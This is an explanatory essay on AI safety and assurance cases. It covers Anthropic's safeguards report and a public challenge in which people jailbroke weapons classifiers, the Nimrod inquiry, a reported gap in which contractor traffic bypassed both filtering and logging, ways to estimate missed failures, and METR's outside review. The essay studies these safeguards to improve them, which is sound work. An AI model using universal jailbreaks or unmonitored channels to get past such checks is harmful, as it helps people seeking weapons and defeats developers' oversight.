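Since 2024, researchers have tried to write safety cases for the most capable general-purpose models. Feakins and colleagues trace most of this work to two proposals, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues. The UK AI Security Institute then published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks. To make an inability argument, researchers identify the tasks an attacker would need help with, test the model on similar tasks, and, if it fails, conclude that it can't provide much help.

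Feakins and colleagues object that one such template supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with evidence but no argument connecting the two. This omission matters because the argument is where a developer would have to explain why a model that fails these tests would also fail at real attacks, and whether the testers elicited the model's best performance.

They also complain that these cases begin when the model is finished. Aircraft are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". For weapons risks, they want a developer to record what dangerous material was in the training data, what later training did to limit its use, what safeguards were added after that, and who accepted the remaining risk. Such a record would be weaker evidence than an aircraft designer's, but AI developers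 could still keep one.

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is one of the more complete assurance cases from a developer. It argues that the company's safeguards are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" its models for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic interprets this as requiring it to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in them. Its threat model is a person with basic scientific training who needs answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months. They would therefore need a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on almost any question in the field.

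The main obstacle is a set of classifiers that block dangerous exchanges as they happen. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier version on the first of eight questions about chemical weapons, but only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautions that the classifiers in its products might be easier to beat, because they were smaller than the ones in the challenge and designed to block fewer harmless requests, and that attackers would improve with practice. It also accepts that protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help.

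That is a reasonable case by the standards of the refund example, with a claim, a threat model, evidence and accepted doubts. But it claims only "significant obstacles" to the most likely paths, which is much weaker than claiming that nobody can use the model to build a weapon, and readers who remember only the conclusion may confuse the two. No government appears to have published a full case for a named model, and the UK institute's work consists of sketches and templates.

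### The Nimrod review

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe. The aircraft's manufacturers had drawn up a safety case for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss. He called the actual one "a lamentable job from start to finish", in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork.

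Haddon-Cave (2017) reports in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its home base had helped to write it, and few of them knew it existed. The ministry signed it off during a PowerPoint session, with 40% of the risks, including the fatal one, still open or not properly dealt with.

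Haddon-Cave blamed part of this on safety cases starting from their conclusion. When the top claim in a diagram is that the aircraft is safe, the people writing the case tend to look for reasons why it is. He preferred the claim that "the risks are controlled", which directs attention to the risks. He wanted to rename the documents "risk cases", keep them short and have front-line staff help to write them. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases, according to his statement that December. But Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry reviewed risk cases and rejected them.

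Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable when people use them properly, but Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies that found a lack of evidence that they work as a regulatory tool. Such evidence is hard to collect, because major accidents are rare and few industries have operated both with and without safety cases under otherwise similar conditions. The company selling the assistant can at least avoid the most obvious mistake in the Nimrod safety case by involving the clerks who used to answer the emails, because they know which complaints tend to go wrong and a consultant probably doesn't.

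### Failures that no subclaim mentions

An assurance case can also fail because of something it leaves out, even if it is careful about everything it covers. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its classifiers for biological weapons had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025, and that about 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors had vetted them, many with checks too weak to stop even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about.

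Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report, which it wrote while the gap was open. Better classifiers or more red teaming would not have helped, because the contractors' messages never reached the classifiers. When Anthropic searched the old transcripts with one of its models and had staff read the most worrying ones, it found no clearly concerning misuse. It nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said that the discovery made other unknown gaps more likely.

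Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects generally to arguing from lists of threats. Anthropic's August report names eight ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe and explains why each is unlikely. He thinks these explanations would be evidence about unlisted threats only if someone else had chosen the eight after Anthropic built its defences, as with a held-out test set. Since Anthropic prepared for those eight in particular, its success against them is a poor guide to how it would handle an unexpected threat.

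The company can borrow his idea by asking an outsider to list the assistant's possible failures before seeing the company's own list. Suppose the company has thought of 12, the outsider thinks of 10, and 8 appear on both lists. If the outsider found 8 of the company's 12, they probably find about two thirds of all the failures there are, so the total is around

12 × 10 / 8 = 15

Together they have found 14 failures, which suggests that they have missed about one. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. Some failures are surely hard for anybody to imagine, so the estimate is too low, but a small overlap between their findings would be a clear warning that they had missed many.

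Where possible, a better defence is an argument that doesn't depend on listing every reason a model might go wrong. The case for the £50 limit depends only on knowing every route by which money can leave, which is a much shorter list.

### Why confidence does not simply multiply

It is tempting to give each subclaim a probability and calculate the rest. If the company is 95% sure of each of the four subclaims about refunds, multiplying gives

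0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the four doubts are independent, but it isn't far wrong here. Without that assumption, the chance that all four subclaims are true could be anywhere from 80%, if no two ever fail together, to 95%, if all four always fail together.

Assuming that safeguards fail independently can be badly wrong when they back each other up, because one cause may defeat them all. The Next Web reports that in the contractor case, a single setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. An assurance case that counted the logs as a separate chance to catch misuse would have overstated the protection.

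The calculation also leaves out the chance that a subclaim is missing, and the 95% is usually an opinion, like the tiny error probability in the Therac-25's safety analysis. Anthropic declined to set a numerical target in its 2025 case because no solid statistics exist for the risk of AI helping someone build such weapons. Readers therefore get words like "low" and "very low", which are hard to check, but a made-up number would be no easier to check and would look more reliable. The company could sensibly give numbers for what it has counted, such as misleading replies in a sample, and describe its other doubts in words.

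### Searching for defeaters and outside review

The usual response to the charge of confirmation bias is to have people look for reasons why the case is wrong. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal to update assurance cases for uses including machine learning and security, calls for a systematic search for such reasons, which it calls defeaters. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes one way to do this, which is to write a counter-case for the opposite claim. For example, an engineer assigned to argue that an email *can* get £60 out of an order has a reason to consider two requests arriving together.

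In practice, engineers often search for defeaters haphazardly. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) finds that engineers describe defeaters inconsistently and have no standard way to document them, which makes them hard to review. It proposes a standard record for each defeater. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) lists common kinds of defeater found in published safety cases. The list could help a team that has run out of ideas, but its creators had not yet tested it with users.

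These methods work only if the people who choose which doubts to consider want to find serious ones. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that if a release matters enough to a developer, it can always write a safety case that convinces the developer itself. The other common response is therefore to have someone independent review the case.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) shows how a reviewer can find weaknesses in the evidence for a safety claim. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest probability they could choose was "<50% chance", which covers both 1% and 49%. Anthropic followed up with the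 five employees whose first answers implied more risk, but not with the others. It also told employees in the survey that their responses were one of the main inputs for ruling the capability in or out.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but found that the evidence in the report did not establish it. METR relied on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the months of public use in which nobody had credibly reported such automation. A reader who checked only whether METR agreed would have missed the gap in the report's evidence, which was the most useful finding. Because a bad argument can have a true conclusion, a defeater that refutes the argument does not prove that the system is dangerous.

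The review was less independent than an inspection by a regulator. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants to limit such control to redactions in future. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees Anthropic, has been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports, but it did not request one for the August report. Anthropic published a review of that report by its own model, Claude Mythos 5, which described one section as more reassuring than the full record supported.

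METR is unlikely to review a small software company, but the shops that buy the company's assistant can do some reviewing themselves. They can ask for the list of doubts the company has accepted, and should probably be concerned if the list is empty.
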